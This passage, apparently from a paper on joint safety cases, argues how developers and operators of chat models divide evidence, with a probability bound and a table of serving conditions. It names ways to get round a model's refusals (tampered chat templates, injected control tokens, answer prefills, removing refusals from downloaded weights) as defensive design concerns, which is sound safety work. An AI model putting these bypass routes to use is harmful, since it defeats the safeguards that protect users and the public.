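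The rule makes whoever serves the file responsible for a tampered template, because they can replace it with the developer's original. This is reasonable for a company but much less so for someone running a chat program at home, who may not know that a template exists. The makers of such programs are better placed to help. They could have the program load a signed template by default and warn users about any other, which would protect people who never write a safety case.

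Compressing a model changes its weights and can alter its behaviour, so tests of the original don't prove how the compressed version behaves. Whoever changes the weights and offers the result to others should repeat the relevant tests or clearly state that nobody has. The original developer already has the tests, so it could reduce this work by publishing its own compressed versions with results for each.

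### Joining the two cases

A model's safety case can list the conditions it assumes, and the serving system's case can show that they hold. If C means that all the conditions hold, the probability of a harmful answer is at most the sum of two terms:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | C) + P(not C)

The developer estimates the probability of harm under the tested conditions, and the operator estimates how often those conditions fail. The sum is an upper limit on the overall probability of harm, because a failed condition won't always lead to harm.

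Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 harmful requests under the tested conditions. A template fault affects 1 in 1,000 requests, and half of the harmful requests it affects get a harmful answer. In total, about 6 in 10,000 harmful requests then get a harmful answer, and the fault causes 5 of those. Making the model ten times safer under the tested conditions would reduce the total only to about 5.1 in 10,000, so the operator should fix the template first.

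The next table gives examples of conditions and the evidence an operator could provide.

| Condition in the model's case | Evidence in the serving system's case |
|---|---|
| The tokenizer alone decides how to cut messages | The interface rejects token numbers or tokenizes the text again |
| Only the template can insert control tokens | An audit of the vocabulary and tests of the message encoder |
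| The model writes the start of its own answer | The server rejects prefills for this model |
| A refusal is valid in every format | Tests of each type of format with harmful requests |
| The template is the one the developer tested | The server checks its fingerprint whenever it loads the model |
| An attacker can make only a limited number of tries | Measurements of how long a red team needs to get around the limit |

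The serving system's safety case also depends on the developer. An operator cannot encode messages safely without knowing every control token in the vocabulary, and it cannot verify a template if the developer never published the original. The serving system's case should list what the operator needs from the developer, preferably early enough for the developer to change the vocabulary.

OpenAI already uses a related arrangement internally. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate reports on a model's capabilities and on the design and effectiveness of its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and judges the remaining risk. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The reports separate capabilities from safeguards, so refusal training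 would be covered in the same report as filters. But the arrangement shows that separate reports can lead to a single decision, which partly answers Feakins and colleagues' worry about fragmented cases.

The arrangement is harder when different companies develop and serve the model. The developer then has to publish its conditions precisely enough for a host to check them, and the host has to report when a condition is no longer met. For example, if a host starts to accept prefills, it can no longer rely on refusal rates that the developer measured without them. Someone has to repeat the tests with prefills or block prefills again.

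When someone downloads a model's weights for a dangerous use, nobody can supply the serving system's half of the joint safety case. The developer can publish the conditions a serving system should meet, but an attacker will ignore them. The model's case therefore has to hold without those conditions, which requires testing what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. The European code already asks signatories to give some outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which would provide part of this evidence.

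If that version could give serious help with large-scale harm, stronger refusals would not justify releasing the weights. The developer could argue that wide access improves society's defences enough to offset the danger, a kind of argument that Clymer and colleagues mention but do not develop. Otherwise, it could keep the weights private and offer the model only through a hosted service, where an operator can enforce the conditions.
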